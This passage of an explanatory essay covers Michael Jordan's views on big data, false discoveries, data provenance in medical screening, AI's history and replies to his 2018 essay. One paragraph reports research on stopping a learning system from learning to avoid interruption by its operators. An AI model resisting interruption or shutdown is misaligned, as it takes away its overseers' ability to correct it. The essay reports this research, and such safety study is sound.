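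Jordan replied that people could have arrived at "parallel is good" and "layering is good" without thinking about brains, and that some had. Hinton may still be right about what kept his own group going through the lean years. They were partly arguing about different things, since a metaphor can lead people to a good idea without being evidence that the resulting machine works like a brain. LeCun sided with Jordan about the evidence. He told Gomes in a separate interview, excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, that his least favourite description of deep learning was "It works just like the brain", because it made the subject sound like magic and encouraged hype. In *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016), his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, he used the example of Clément Ader, who modelled an aircraft on a bat in the 1890s, and advised taking inspiration from the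 brain without copying it.

Jordan would not have ruled out such inspiration either. He credited the image of the brain as a highly parallel machine with helping computer scientists in the early 1980s think beyond computers that take one step at a time. He was much harsher about chips that imitate neural circuits. He said their designers had no learning method that could take in data and solve a problem, only faith that something brain-like would turn out to do something useful.

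Later experiments have made his remark about backpropagation look too confident. In February 2026 Mark Harnett, Valerio Francioni and colleagues at MIT published a study of mice that could earn a sugary reward by controlling eight to ten of their own neurons, making some more active and others less. The mice learned this within a week, and the two groups of neurons received opposite error signals at their dendrites. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn. Neurons in the cortex can therefore receive individual corrections, as units do in backpropagation. The experiment does not show that the brain computes those corrections by passing errors back through many layers. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) proposes a circuit that could do so and tests it in simulation, but still treats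 the idea as a hypothesis.

Jordan's advice has held up better for engineers. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning methods, found no biologically plausible alternative that matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with computer hardware.

### Vision and language

The ImageNet results impressed Jordan less than they did many others. He accepted that programs could recognise faces and name a cup or a dog in a picture, but said that people can cope with cluttered scenes and work out what would happen if they sat on something or put an object on top of it. He compared the new methods to Newton's apple, from which physicists learned something important about forces without understanding all of physics.

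Asked on Reddit how he would spend a billion dollars, Jordan chose a "NASA-size program" on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He doubted that deep learning would solve the field's problems. Its results seemed weaker to him in language than in vision, and he was not convinced that the way forward was to combine huge amounts of data with "black-box" learning systems, whose workings are hard to inspect.

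In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), Christopher Manning, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, accepted Jordan's first doubt but not his second. He noted that deep learning had cut errors in speech and object recognition by a quarter or a half in one step, but had not produced comparable gains in higher-level language tasks. Still, he found the general approach powerful, in which a researcher chooses the structure and the goal and the system works out its own representations. Jordan's second doubt was more consequential because LLMs later combined the two ingredients he distrusted.

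### Why more data can mean more false findings

Jordan rarely used neural networks when he advised companies. He told his Reddit readers that companies more often asked him how to put error bars on the answers from a database, how to tell when a system had broken, or whether one thing caused another. These questions were close to his work for the US National Research Council, where he chaired a committee on massive data. The committee had concluded that "assertions of knowledge require control over errors". The American Statistical Association (2013) quoted the committee's warning that large data sets usually grow in columns as well as rows, meaning that they record more facts about each person as well as more people.

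Extra columns cause trouble because the number of possible hypotheses grows much faster than the number of columns. Take a database with 20 yes-or-no columns, such as whether someone lives in Beijing, cycles to work or smokes. An analyst wants to know whether people who share some set of these traits have more heart attacks. Each trait is either in the set or not, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets, counting the empty one. By a common convention, researchers report a finding if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. If none of the traits is related to heart attacks, and the database is large enough to test every set, the analyst will report on average 0.05 × 1,048,576, or about 52,000, false findings.

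Jordan told Gomes that, with enough columns, some combination will predict any outcome perfectly by chance. If a study has ten people, a column filled in by coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the outcome for all ten, so a million such columns will contain about a thousand perfect predictors. With 40 people, each column's chance drops to about one in a trillion, and the million columns will almost certainly contain none. More people therefore help a great deal, but there is a danger when, as Jordan put it, the appetite for hypotheses grows faster than the statistical strength of the data.

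The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each of the 1,048,576 tests then has to pass a threshold of about 0.000005 percent, or one in 21 million. The chance of even one false finding is at most 5 percent, because the separate chances add up to no more than that. But this makes real effects harder to find. Suppose the traits do include 100 real effects of moderate size, each about three times its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate).

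| Threshold for each test | Average number of false findings | Real effects found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | about 52,000 | about 85 |
| 1 in 21 million | about 0.05 | fewer than 1 |

Fewer than two findings in a thousand are real with the first threshold, and the analyst usually finds nothing with the second, stricter one. The analyst would need nearly five times as much data to detect 85 of the effects at the stricter threshold. Statisticians have also devised a compromise that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of trying to avoid every one. It suits a laboratory that can recheck each lead better than a hospital that will act on the result.

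Another check is to test a finding on data the analyst has not yet used. Of 52,000 false findings, only about 2,600 would pass a second test at the 5 percent threshold. ML researchers routinely do this. The ImageNet organisers, for example, scored entries on photographs whose labels they had withheld, so chance combinations don't explain the fall in error rates. But a user can't tell from an overall error rate of 6.7 percent which answers are likely to be wrong. Jordan wanted error bars on every prediction, which he said much of the ML literature lacked, and he expected reliable methods for producing them to take decades to develop.

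Jordan compared analysts who ignored such matters to people who build thousands of bridges without any science, not knowing in advance which will stand and which will fall. He also predicted a "big-data winter" after too many broken promises. Within two to five years, he said, people would say that big data had come and gone, and researchers would struggle to get money for data analysis. He expected the field itself to carry on because it was real and people needed it.

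LeCun had described a similar cycle that February. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he listed earlier waves of AI that had ended in a backlash, including graphical models, one of Jordan's specialities, and said the same might happen to deep learning.

### The dispute over the headline

*IEEE Spectrum* ran the interview under a headline about "the Delusions of Big Data". According to the opening paragraph, big data would lead to disasters comparable to a national epidemic of collapsing bridges, and brain-inspired chips were likely to prove "a fool's errand". On 22 October Jordan protested in a post called *Big Data, Hype, the Media and Other Provocative Words to Put in a Title*, on the website of AMPLab, his research laboratory at Berkeley. Domagoj (2014) quoted the post's main point in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*, a message to a university mailing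 list. Jordan considered big data "a transformative topic" that was changing universities and society, not a delusion.

Bob Carpenter took Jordan's side on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Gomes replied in the comments that he had taped the conversation, edited the transcript and sent it to Jordan, who returned it with a few minor corrections. Jordan had not seen the headline, which an editor wrote, or the opening paragraph, which Gomes wrote, but had approved everything else. Gomes thought both were fair, though he said that in hindsight they would happily have shown them to Jordan. He added that Jordan had accepted in his post that the core of the article was "me in my own words".

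The interview shows that Gomes quoted Jordan accurately, but that Jordan was right to object to how his views were presented. Jordan talked about collapsing bridges and called work on brain-like chips a matter of faith. But he never called big data a delusion, and he warned of disasters only if people ignored sources of error. The opening paragraph also said computer vision was no further along than physics when Newton sat under his tree, whereas Jordan had used Newton's apple to say that researchers had learned something important. *Machine Learning Expert Michael Jordan On the Delusions of Big Data*, posted by agent elevator on the news site Slashdot, repeated the opening paragraph almost word for word as a summary of Jordan's views. After reading Jordan, Gomes and a response by LeCun, Gelman thought that all three were saying much the same thing.

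### The singularity and the Turing test

Gomes also asked whether Jordan would think more or less of someone who believed in the singularity. Jordan said that, luckily, he never met such people. When Gomes pressed him, he described the subject as partly philosophy and partly literature, like science fiction, rather than an academic discipline. As far as he could tell, it produced no algorithmic ideas. He said he would enjoy the conversation, but it did not inform his work.

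That may well have been true of his work, but it is a poor reason for dismissing the subject, because people who ask what very capable machines would do to society are asking about consequences. An engineer can study what happens to a town when a dam breaks without learning how to build a better dam. Jordan's own forecast of a big-data winter was also about how investors and the public would behave, not about algorithms. It matters more whether evidence and argument can improve the answers. daemonmaker thought they could, because nothing prevented people from discussing the subject with sound arguments, even though it attracted some cranks.

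In his February interview, LeCun said he expected machines to rival human intelligence eventually, but did not believe in the singularity, because growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After five years it reaches 32. If it instead follows an S-curve with the same initial growth and a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 31, a difference that would be hard to notice. After 15 years the first quantity is 32,768 and the second about 970. LeCun's argument is a good reason not to extend a curve forever, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. If the ceiling is far above human ability, machines could become much more capable than people before progress levels off.

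Questions about consequences can also lead to algorithms. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University asked how to stop a learning system from learning to avoid interruption by its operators. They proved that one standard learning method already met their condition and showed how to modify another to meet it. Their work came after Jordan's interview, but it began with the kind of worry that he regarded as entertainment.

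Jordan was more careful about the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. Jordan expected "a slow accumulation of capabilities" in speech, vision and language, probably with no single moment when people would want to announce a new intelligent entity. He thought that systems like Google already had a certain level of artificial intelligence, and agreed that by "intelligent" he meant useful. On this view, intelligence could be spread through the infrastructure around people instead of sitting in one machine. He thought a program passing the test would be a media event of no great importance.

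Hinton was also dissatisfied with the test but wanted a harder one. He suggested asking a machine questions about pictures, because programs that merely rearrange text can fool people, who read meaning into the replies.

Jordan's expectation of gradual progress counts against stories in which a machine suddenly wakes up. It is a weaker objection to the argument for extinction risk, which requires machines to overtake people at many tasks, but not on any identifiable day. Slow progress would, however, give developers more time to find faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones.

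## The 2018 essay "The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"

In April 2018 Jordan posted an essay on Medium, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. It made his position widely known, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in its first issue in 2019, along with replies from other researchers. In his 2014 interviews Jordan had mostly complained about hype. In the essay he explained that the hype mattered to him because he thought talk of thinking machines distracted from an engineering problem that was already causing deaths.

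His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large systems of people, computers and data already make life-or-death decisions, and some of them fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. They can fail because of how their parts fit together, even when each part works well.
3. No existing field teaches the principles for designing such systems.
4. Building a machine that thinks as people do would not supply those principles, and people can develop them without such a machine.
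5. Society should therefore create a new branch of engineering for these systems, and not wait for AI to deliver one.

### The white spots

Around 2004, Jordan's pregnant wife had an ultrasound scan. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the fetus's heart, said they were markers for Down syndrome and put the risk at 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would settle the question, but it had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

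Jordan traced the numbers to a British study from about ten years earlier, which had found that the spots, a sign of calcium build-up, helped to predict Down syndrome. But the scanner in the clinic had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, and Jordan suspected it was picking up harmless specks that the older machine would have missed. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses had gone up a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter.

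Jordan didn't give the figures behind the 1 in 20, but some illustrative numbers show how a sharper scanner could change it. Suppose that 1 in 400 fetuses has Down syndrome. The old scanner shows spots in 42 percent of affected fetuses (its sensitivity) and in 2 percent of unaffected ones (its false-positive rate). By Bayes' rule, the risk after a doctor sees spots is

(1/400 × 0.42) / (1/400 × 0.42 + 399/400 × 0.02) = 1/20.

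Now suppose that the new scanner has a false-positive rate of 10 percent and the same sensitivity. In 40,000 pregnancies, 100 of them affected, the two machines compare like this:

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with spots | 42 | 42 |
| Unaffected fetuses with spots | 798 | 3,990 |
| Risk if there are spots | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 96 |

A sharper scanner might also find spots in more of the affected fetuses. But even if it found them in all 100, the risk would be 100 in 4,090, or about 1 in 41.

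The difference matters for the decision about amniocentesis. If 6,000 women with spots have the procedure, about 20 will lose the pregnancy because of it. The procedure would identify 300 affected fetuses with the old scanner, or 15 for every loss, but only about 63 with the new one, or three for every loss. Parents decide how to weigh these outcomes, but they need the right number to do so sensibly.

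Later evidence suggests that 1 in 20 was too high for most pregnancies, regardless of the scanner. In the medical review *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci*, Oyelese, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the spots appear in 4 to 7 percent of fetuses with a normal number of chromosomes, and in as many as 25 to 30 percent of fetuses of Asian descent. Fetuses with Down syndrome are only about 1.5 to 3 times as likely to have them. In the illustration above, the ratio is 21 for the old scanner and 4.2 for the new one. With a ratio of 3, a risk of 1 in 400 rises only to about 1 in 134, and a woman would need a risk of about 1 in 58 before the scan to reach 1 in 20 after it.

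So Jordan was probably right to doubt the number, but his explanation is harder to confirm. He relied on a difference in resolution and the geneticist's recollection. His daughter's health adds almost no evidence, since 19 out of 20 such pregnancies would have been unaffected even if the quoted risk had been correct. Differences between patient populations may have mattered as much as the difference in resolution. *Segmental aneuploidies in fetuses with isolated echogenic intracardiac focus* gives reported incidences from 0.86 to 30 percent and notes that ethnicity affects them.

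Jordan added that a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", which he didn't publish, had convinced him that many thousands of people worldwide got the same diagnosis that day, that many of them chose amniocentesis and that a number of babies died needlessly. A Welsh study of 30,078 pregnant women, *Prevalence of defined ultrasound findings of unknown significance* (2015), found the spots in 43.7 of every 1,000 pregnancies. With roughly 370,000 births a day worldwide, scanning every pregnancy would turn up about 16,000 cases a day. Many women had no such scan in 2004, and not every doctor who saw spots would have quoted a higher risk, so "many thousands" is possible but on the high side. For every 1,000 women who had amniocentesis only because of the spots, about three would have lost the pregnancy, but nobody knows how many such women there were.

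Jordan's main conclusion does not depend on that estimate. The British study may have been sound and the geneticist was doing her job, but the clinic had a sharper scanner and used the study's number without checking that the conditions behind it still held. Jordan called this a problem of provenance, the record of where data came from and under what conditions. He extended the term to include what people had inferred from the data and whether the inference applied to the case in hand. He had worked this out for one pregnancy and wanted a medical system that would do it for everyone without such close human attention. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice for an American computing research body, Wright (2018) recommended the essay but drew nearly the opposite lesson, that people cannot skip detailed oversight of AI.

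Programs that read mammograms now have the same problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on images from 115,973 British women. It flagged 6.3 percent of women for further examination when the images came from an older scanner, but 10.9 percent when they came from a newer model by the same manufacturer. The researchers then ran it at 12 London sites, without using its results in anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016. On images from 2023, it flagged 11 to 12 percent of women, while the first human reader flagged 4 to 5 percent. The program still ranked images by risk as well as before, but the 2016 threshold no longer suited the newer images.

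*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites an even closer parallel. A program began to flag about four times as many women after a software upgrade changed the sharpness of the images, although the human eye could hardly see the difference. Resetting the threshold brought the rate back to normal. This is better evidence for Jordan's point than his own story, because researchers measured the rates before and after the change.

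Doctors have since gained a better screening test for Down syndrome. Introduced in 2011, it examines fragments of DNA in the mother's blood and detects more than 99 percent of cases. After a low-risk result, the remaining chance is usually below 1 in 10,000, so even a threefold increase leaves it very small. Oyelese and colleagues therefore regard the spots, when they occur alone, as a normal variation. The better test solved the problem without the worldwide medical system Jordan imagined. However, the review also found that many clinicians still report the spots much as before, the kind of failure his system was meant to prevent.

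### Three aims under one name

Jordan thought that the single term "AI" made such problems hard to see, so he divided the subject into three parts. *Human-imitative AI* is the original aim of building a machine that thinks like a person. *Intelligence augmentation* (IA) is computing that extends human abilities. A search engine extends memory and factual knowledge, a translation program helps people communicate, and software that generates sounds and images gives artists new material. He wrote that such services did little reasoning in 2018 and mostly matched strings of text and found numerical patterns that people could use.

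Jordan uses *intelligent infrastructure* (II) to mean networks of data, computation and physical things that support human life at large scale. His main example is the medical system he wished had existed in 2004. It would link doctors with devices in and around patients' bodies, and combine blood tests, DNA, environmental data and published research. It would also track how relevant and reliable each piece of information was, much as banks track payments. He acknowledged that such a system would raise problems of privacy, security and legal liability, but considered them solvable.

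The division is useful because it separates questions that people often confuse. A hospital that wants fewer false alarms needs good records and suitable thresholds, whether or not its software resembles a human mind. But the three terms describe aims, and one machine can serve several of them. Translation was a goal of AI research long before it became a service for travellers. An LLM that imitates human conversation can also help a doctor look something up, or run inside a hospital's records system.

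### Where the ideas came from

Jordan used history to argue that most of what people were calling AI had not come from the attempt to imitate human thought. In his account, John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" while at Dartmouth College, apparently to distinguish his logic-based programme from Wiener's cybernetics, which had close ties to statistics and control theory. Jordan found it ironic that Wiener's approach had since prevailed under McCarthy's term.

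McCarthy confirmed the rivalry in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that one reason for the new term was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought that field's emphasis on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The term is slightly older than Jordan's "late 1950s", because McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) used it in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed a two-month, ten-man study of how machines could use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. The proposal also covered networks of artificial neurons, so its subject was wider than logic.

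McCarthy's recollections fit the label "human-imitative" less well. He wrote that the group had not considered human behaviour "except as a clue to possible effective ways of doing tasks", and that only Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied it. The label has some basis, since the proposal did mention simulating intelligence, but it combines two aims, building a machine that resembles a person and building one that can do whatever a person can. The argument for extinction risk doesn't require the resemblance. A chess program that searches millions of positions can beat a human while playing very differently from one.

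Jordan's other historical example is backpropagation's debt to control theory, which he later described to Hanson as well. Control engineers had to work out how a rocket's thrust at each moment would affect where it ended up. Let *x*(*k*) be the rocket's state at step *k*, meaning its position and speed, and *u*(*k*) the thrust. The next state is

*x*(*k* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*k*), *u*(*k*)).

Let λ(*k*) be the rate at which the final result changes with the state at step *k*. It is easy to find at the last step, and the engineers then work backwards:

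λ(*k*) = λ(*k* + 1) · ∂*f*/∂*x*(*k*).

The effect of the thrust at step *k* is λ(*k* + 1) · ∂*f*/∂*u*(*k*). For example, suppose a craft moves along a straight line for three steps, and in each step it moves by its current speed before a push changes that speed. An extra unit of push moves the end point by two units if it comes in the first step, by one in the second, and by none in the third, because the craft has already made its last move. If the craft stops short, the program should increase the first push most. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) sets out how this corresponds to a neural network, with layers in place of moments in time and weights in place of thrust.

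Histories of the method largely support Jordan. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Henry Kelley (1960) and Arthur Bryson (1961) with repeatedly applying the chain rule to reduce errors in multi-stage systems. It credits Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks, with the first explicit, efficient version for arbitrary networks. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) finds the essence of the method in Soviet control theory from about 1960.

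Jordan also wrote that one early use was to optimise the thrust of the Apollo spacecraft. That example is less exact, because Bryson's group worked on missiles and on the fastest climb for a supersonic aircraft. The guidance of Apollo's Saturn V rocket did use optimal control theory, but that theory is much broader than this calculation.

The rivalry with Wiener may even have delayed backpropagation's arrival in AI. *backstory of backpropagation*, an essay on the competing claims to the invention, considers why the first generation of neural network researchers missed a method so close to what control theorists already knew. Among its guesses is that they were trying to keep their distance from cybernetics, though it ranks this explanation as the least likely.

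Jordan described the recent use of "AI" as a rebranding of ML. By about 2000, Amazon was using ML to detect fraud, predict the needs of its supply chain and recommend products. People later called the combination of ML with large databases "data science", and then "AI". He thought statisticians would be surprised to find themselves called AI researchers. This is a persuasive account of the name in 2018, but a method's origin doesn't limit what it can do. For example, engineers first used backpropagation-like calculations to steer aircraft, and others later used them to train LLMs.

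### Whether imitating people is enough

Jordan's central claim in the essay is that success in human-imitative AI is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for solving the important problems of intelligence augmentation (IA) and intelligent infrastructure (II).

Jordan used self-driving cars to show that matching human abilities is not sufficient. A car that could see and steer as well as a person would still be one of many on the road. He expected the overall transport system to look more like air-traffic control than today's crowd of inattentive drivers, and to depend on huge amounts of shared data. The example is weaker than it seemed in 2018, since driverless taxis now carry passengers on ordinary streets without such a system.

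Medicine provides better evidence. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a possible condition and decide what to do. The three LLMs tested identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases on their own. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people who used any source they liked. The researchers traced the gap to the interaction between people and models, which standard tests of medical knowledge had not predicted. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary facts from users.

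LLMs might do more good advising clinicians than patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had help from an LLM and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the help cut the odds of failure by 23 percent, but the uncertainty range extended from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. The help was safe, and any benefit was probably modest.

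Both studies support Jordan's claim about partial successes, since they show that a system can contain a great deal of medical knowledge and still do little for patients. His ultrasound story suggests that even human-level intelligence would not be enough. The British researchers and the geneticist had that intelligence, but his family still received the number without the conditions that made it valid.

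The same story also contains an objection. Jordan noticed the mistake because he was trained in statistics and took the time to check. He accepted that a trained person could check individual cases, but wanted a better system because nobody could check them all. An AI as capable as Jordan, and cheap enough to run for every patient, could check them all. It would still need records of which scanner each study had used, so provenance would still be necessary. But if those records existed, such an AI could replace a good part of the system that Jordan wanted people to design.

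### Whether it is necessary

Some people told Jordan that building human-imitative AI was the best way to solve the problems of IA and II, because such a machine could then solve them. He replied that nobody developed civil engineering by setting out to build an artificial bricklayer or carpenter. He also asked whether people who wanted chemical factories should first have created an artificial chemist to work out how to build them.

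Jordan's claim that human-imitative AI is unnecessary is clearly right if taken literally, since search engines and fraud detection worked well long before computers could hold a conversation. But the people he was answering thought that such AI was the "best bet", and it could be the best bet without being necessary.

The historical argument is also weaker than it seems. The first civil engineers had no means of building an artificial bricklayer, so their not trying is little evidence about whether it would have been a good plan. The choice of a bricklayer also favors the argument, because even a perfect bricklayer would not know how to design a bridge. A general problem-solver could lay the bricks and also do the engineering, by studying why bridges fall, testing materials and writing the design rules. McCarthy and colleagues had something like this in mind in 1955, when they hoped for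 machines that would improve themselves.

The artificial chemist is a fairer comparison, and people have begun to build one. In *Context is all you need* (2026), one LLM agent designs a chemical process, such as separating a mixture, and a second writes the design in the language of a simulation program and runs it. *From Text to Simulation* (2026) describes a group of agents that completed designs in 89 percent less time than three doctoral students in chemical engineering. The simulator found a consistent solution for all of the students' designs and most of the agents' designs.

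These agents design factories on a computer but don't build them. They also depend on simulators and knowledge of chemistry that people developed without any artificial chemist, which supports Jordan's view that the engineering comes first. But they now do some of the design work using general-purpose LLMs, so his question about the artificial chemist sounds much less absurd than it did in 2018.

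Some people argue that AI should begin by copying human intelligence because it is the only kind we know. Jordan replied that people reason badly in some ways and did not evolve to make decisions on the scale that II requires. This is a good argument against copying people, but it is also a reason to want something better than human intelligence. He granted that someone could imagine an AI that corrected human failings and handled problems of any size, but he called this science fiction and said it should not be the main strategy.

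Jordan gave no separate argument that a general problem-solver is impossible. He did write that high-level reasoning was still elusive after sixty years and that researchers were very far from human-imitative AI. Those were reasonable grounds in 2018 for thinking such a machine was distant, but they don't show that it cannot exist. His practical advice doesn't depend on its being impossible. Patients were already having amniocentesis because of doubtful numbers, so it made sense to improve medical systems without waiting for a machine that might take decades. That is a reason to work on data provenance now, but not a reason to ignore what a general problem-solver would do if someone built one.

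The phrase "science fiction" also lets Jordan dismiss the danger without discussing it. The essay mentions "superhuman nightmares" only in passing, to say that the real subject is something else. A machine that could do all the engineering itself would be both more useful and more dangerous than Jordan allowed. His reasons for setting aside its benefits and dangers hold only if it is far off, because then people can't count on its help and have little to fear from it soon.

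### A new branch of engineering

As in 2014, Jordan drew a comparison with building bridges before civil engineering existed. He thought the new discipline already had ingredients such as statistics, algorithms and optimisation, but lacked the principles for combining them safely. It would also need the social sciences and the humanities, because much of the data would come from people.

He listed several problems that human-imitative AI research did not treat as central:

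- Stores of knowledge change quickly and may contradict each other.
- A system may have a lot of data about a few people and very little about most.
- Organisations that compete with each other may not want to share data.
- People respond to incentives and prices, so a system that connects them can create a market.

Medical physicists regularly test the equipment used in British breast screening, so a sceptic could reply that existing professions already deal with such problems. But the audit by Mackenzie and colleagues shows how much extra work adding AI can create. They collected settings from 498 mammography machines of seven models, with up to seven software versions per model. Manufacturers recorded how they had processed an image, but each stored the information in a different place in the file. One screening centre apparently had its own custom settings. A program trained on images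 from some of these machines could behave differently on others, and a hospital would have trouble working out why. Mackenzie and colleagues divide the responsibility for preventing this among the AI suppliers, the equipment manufacturers, the screening centres and the physicists.

Even a hospital that knows what to watch for may not notice a fault quickly. When Google's program flagged too many women in London, the researchers noticed within about two weeks and changed the threshold, which reduced the rate at both screening services. A program that missed cancers would be harder to catch, because screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in that part of the study. Chance alone would make such a count vary by about nine in either direction, so a program that missed one cancer in ten could easily go unnoticed.

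## The replies to the essay and Jordan's answer, 2018 to 2021

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published Jordan's essay in July 2019 with eleven invited commentaries and his reply, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics". *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reprints much of the reply. Most of the commentators accepted Jordan's framing, and he counted only two who did not. Their objections led him to develop an idea he had only hinted at in the essay, that a market is a form of intelligence that engineers can learn from.

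### What the commentators added

David Donoho, a Stanford statistician, described most current AI as "recycled intelligence", in which a program makes new decisions by reusing records of what people did when faced with a task. The program may do better than the people because it doesn't get tired or act on impulse. Donoho refused to call this augmentation because it doesn't extend what people can do, and he warned that it "may give systematically wrong answers". His example was the spelling checker, which is as likely to embarrass a careful speller as to help.

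Jordan thought the phrase exactly right for supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples that people have labelled. But a program trained this way can become more accurate than the people who labelled its examples. Suppose five doctors each label scans correctly 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right about 94 percent of the time, so a program that learns to give the majority's answer can outperform each of them. Donoho's worry is that if all five learned the same outdated rule, they will make the same mistakes and the program will repeat them.

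Jordan added that some systems learn differently. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, tried vast numbers of moves in a simulator and kept those that succeeded. He called this "trial-and-error-with-simulator intelligence". This exception is important because trial and error can let a system surpass its teachers wherever a computer can check the result. LLM developers later used this method to improve their models at mathematics and programming.

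Neither Jordan nor the roboticist Rodney Brooks, another commentator, thought these two methods had brought McCarthy's original goal within reach. Brooks (2017) had already complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. In a blog post, *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no winged aircraft will reach and which will stay out of reach "for a long, long time". But he points out that two hundred years ago nobody could have made a convincing case for or against chemical rockets getting there. If people are equally ignorant about what human-level AI requires, they have little basis for ruling out that it will come soon.

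Other commentators discussed whether imitating people was the right aim. Candès, Duchi and Sabatti (2019), in *Comments on Michael Jordan’s Essay “The AI Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*, noted that a machine that imitates people inherits their limits. Jordan agreed, and gave the example of instruments that detect light the eye cannot see. Maria Fasli, a computer scientist, stressed that people were much better than machines at applying what they had learned from one problem to a completely different one. Jordan welcomed her comments partly because they would stop readers from thinking that he opposed research on human-imitative AI.

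Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT and one of the two dissenters, wanted computers to model people's failings as well as their abilities. He calls this "artificial stupidity" and applies it to automated investment services in *Why robo-advisers need artificial stupidity*. These services cannot yet stop their customers from making bad decisions. A service may choose an excellent portfolio for someone who then panics and sells everything after a 30 percent fall. A program that could predict the panic might choose a less volatile portfolio instead.

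Jordan replied that Lo's idea was intelligence augmentation under another name, perhaps "stupidity mitigation". He was right about the category, but the idea also bears on extinction risk. Someone who can predict when people will panic can exploit them as easily as protect them. The argument for extinction risk includes the possibility that machines will become better than people at persuasion.

In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”* (2019), the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz praised Jordan's call for systems that "work as claimed", but thought he had left out a historical lesson and a crucial part of the engineering challenge. She discussed an old dispute between AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Broadly, AI researchers wanted machines to do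 more on their own, while human-computer interaction researchers wanted to give people better tools. Jordan said he wasn't sure which side he was on, since neither had taken much interest in statistics or optimisation. If he had to choose, he would accept the human-computer label in a broad sense, because he cared more about connecting computers to the outside world than about using them to study the mind.

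Welling (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Intelligence Engineering*, drew attention to the role of industry. Jordan agreed that industry's role was essential, but accused companies of promising that AI would solve problems it was nowhere near solving. He thought such promises let them avoid rethinking an unhealthy business model, and said he had one company in mind but did not name it. In 2019, then, he directed his complaint about distraction at companies that oversold AI at least as much as at people who feared it.

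### Martians and restaurants

The other dissenter was Brendan McCord, who founded the US Defense Department's first applied AI organisation and wrote its first AI strategy, according to the Aspen Institute's *Brendan McCord*. McCord asked what should guide researchers if not the brain, and found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be".

Jordan answered with some science fiction of his own, in which Martian computer scientists look to Earth for ideas that might make their clumsy machines more intelligent. They notice brains, but cannot work out how a hundred billion intricately connected cells produce abstract thought. They also notice that almost every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. Nobody directs the whole supply. Farmers, wholesalers and cooks make local decisions, each knowing only a small part of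 the information the system uses.

Prices carry much of the information. If frost destroys part of a tomato crop, the price rises. A pizzeria pays the higher price, a café takes a salad off the menu, and a grower in another region finds it worth sending a lorry, all without needing to know about the frost. Jordan argued that this system is intelligent by any reasonable definition, because it is adaptive and robust and has worked at both small and large scale for thousands of years. The principles behind it are also less mysterious than those of the brain.

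This is a good answer to McCord, who had asked only for another model, but it makes the food supply sound a little too reliable. In the spring of 2020, shops in several countries ran out of flour while suppliers to restaurants had food they could not sell, because factories and delivery networks could not switch quickly from large sacks to small bags. The market adjusted within months, but local decisions had not prepared it for a sudden change that affected everyone.

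Jordan wanted economics to join computer science and statistics as an equal partner. He said much the same in the Center for Data Innovation's *5 Q's for Dr. Michael I. Jordan* (2020), where he complained that the latest wave of AI had focused narrowly on systems that learn from vast amounts of data.

### The road to the airport

Jordan's main practical example was an app that recommends a route to the airport. The app is harmless if few people use it, but if many do, it may send them all the same way and cause a traffic jam. His remedy was to let drivers in a hurry pay more for a faster route, while others save their money for another day.

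A made-up example shows what a price can add. Suppose 2,000 drivers can choose between two roads. The back road always takes 40 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. A quarter of the drivers are in a hurry and would pay $1 for each minute saved, and the rest would pay 20 cents.

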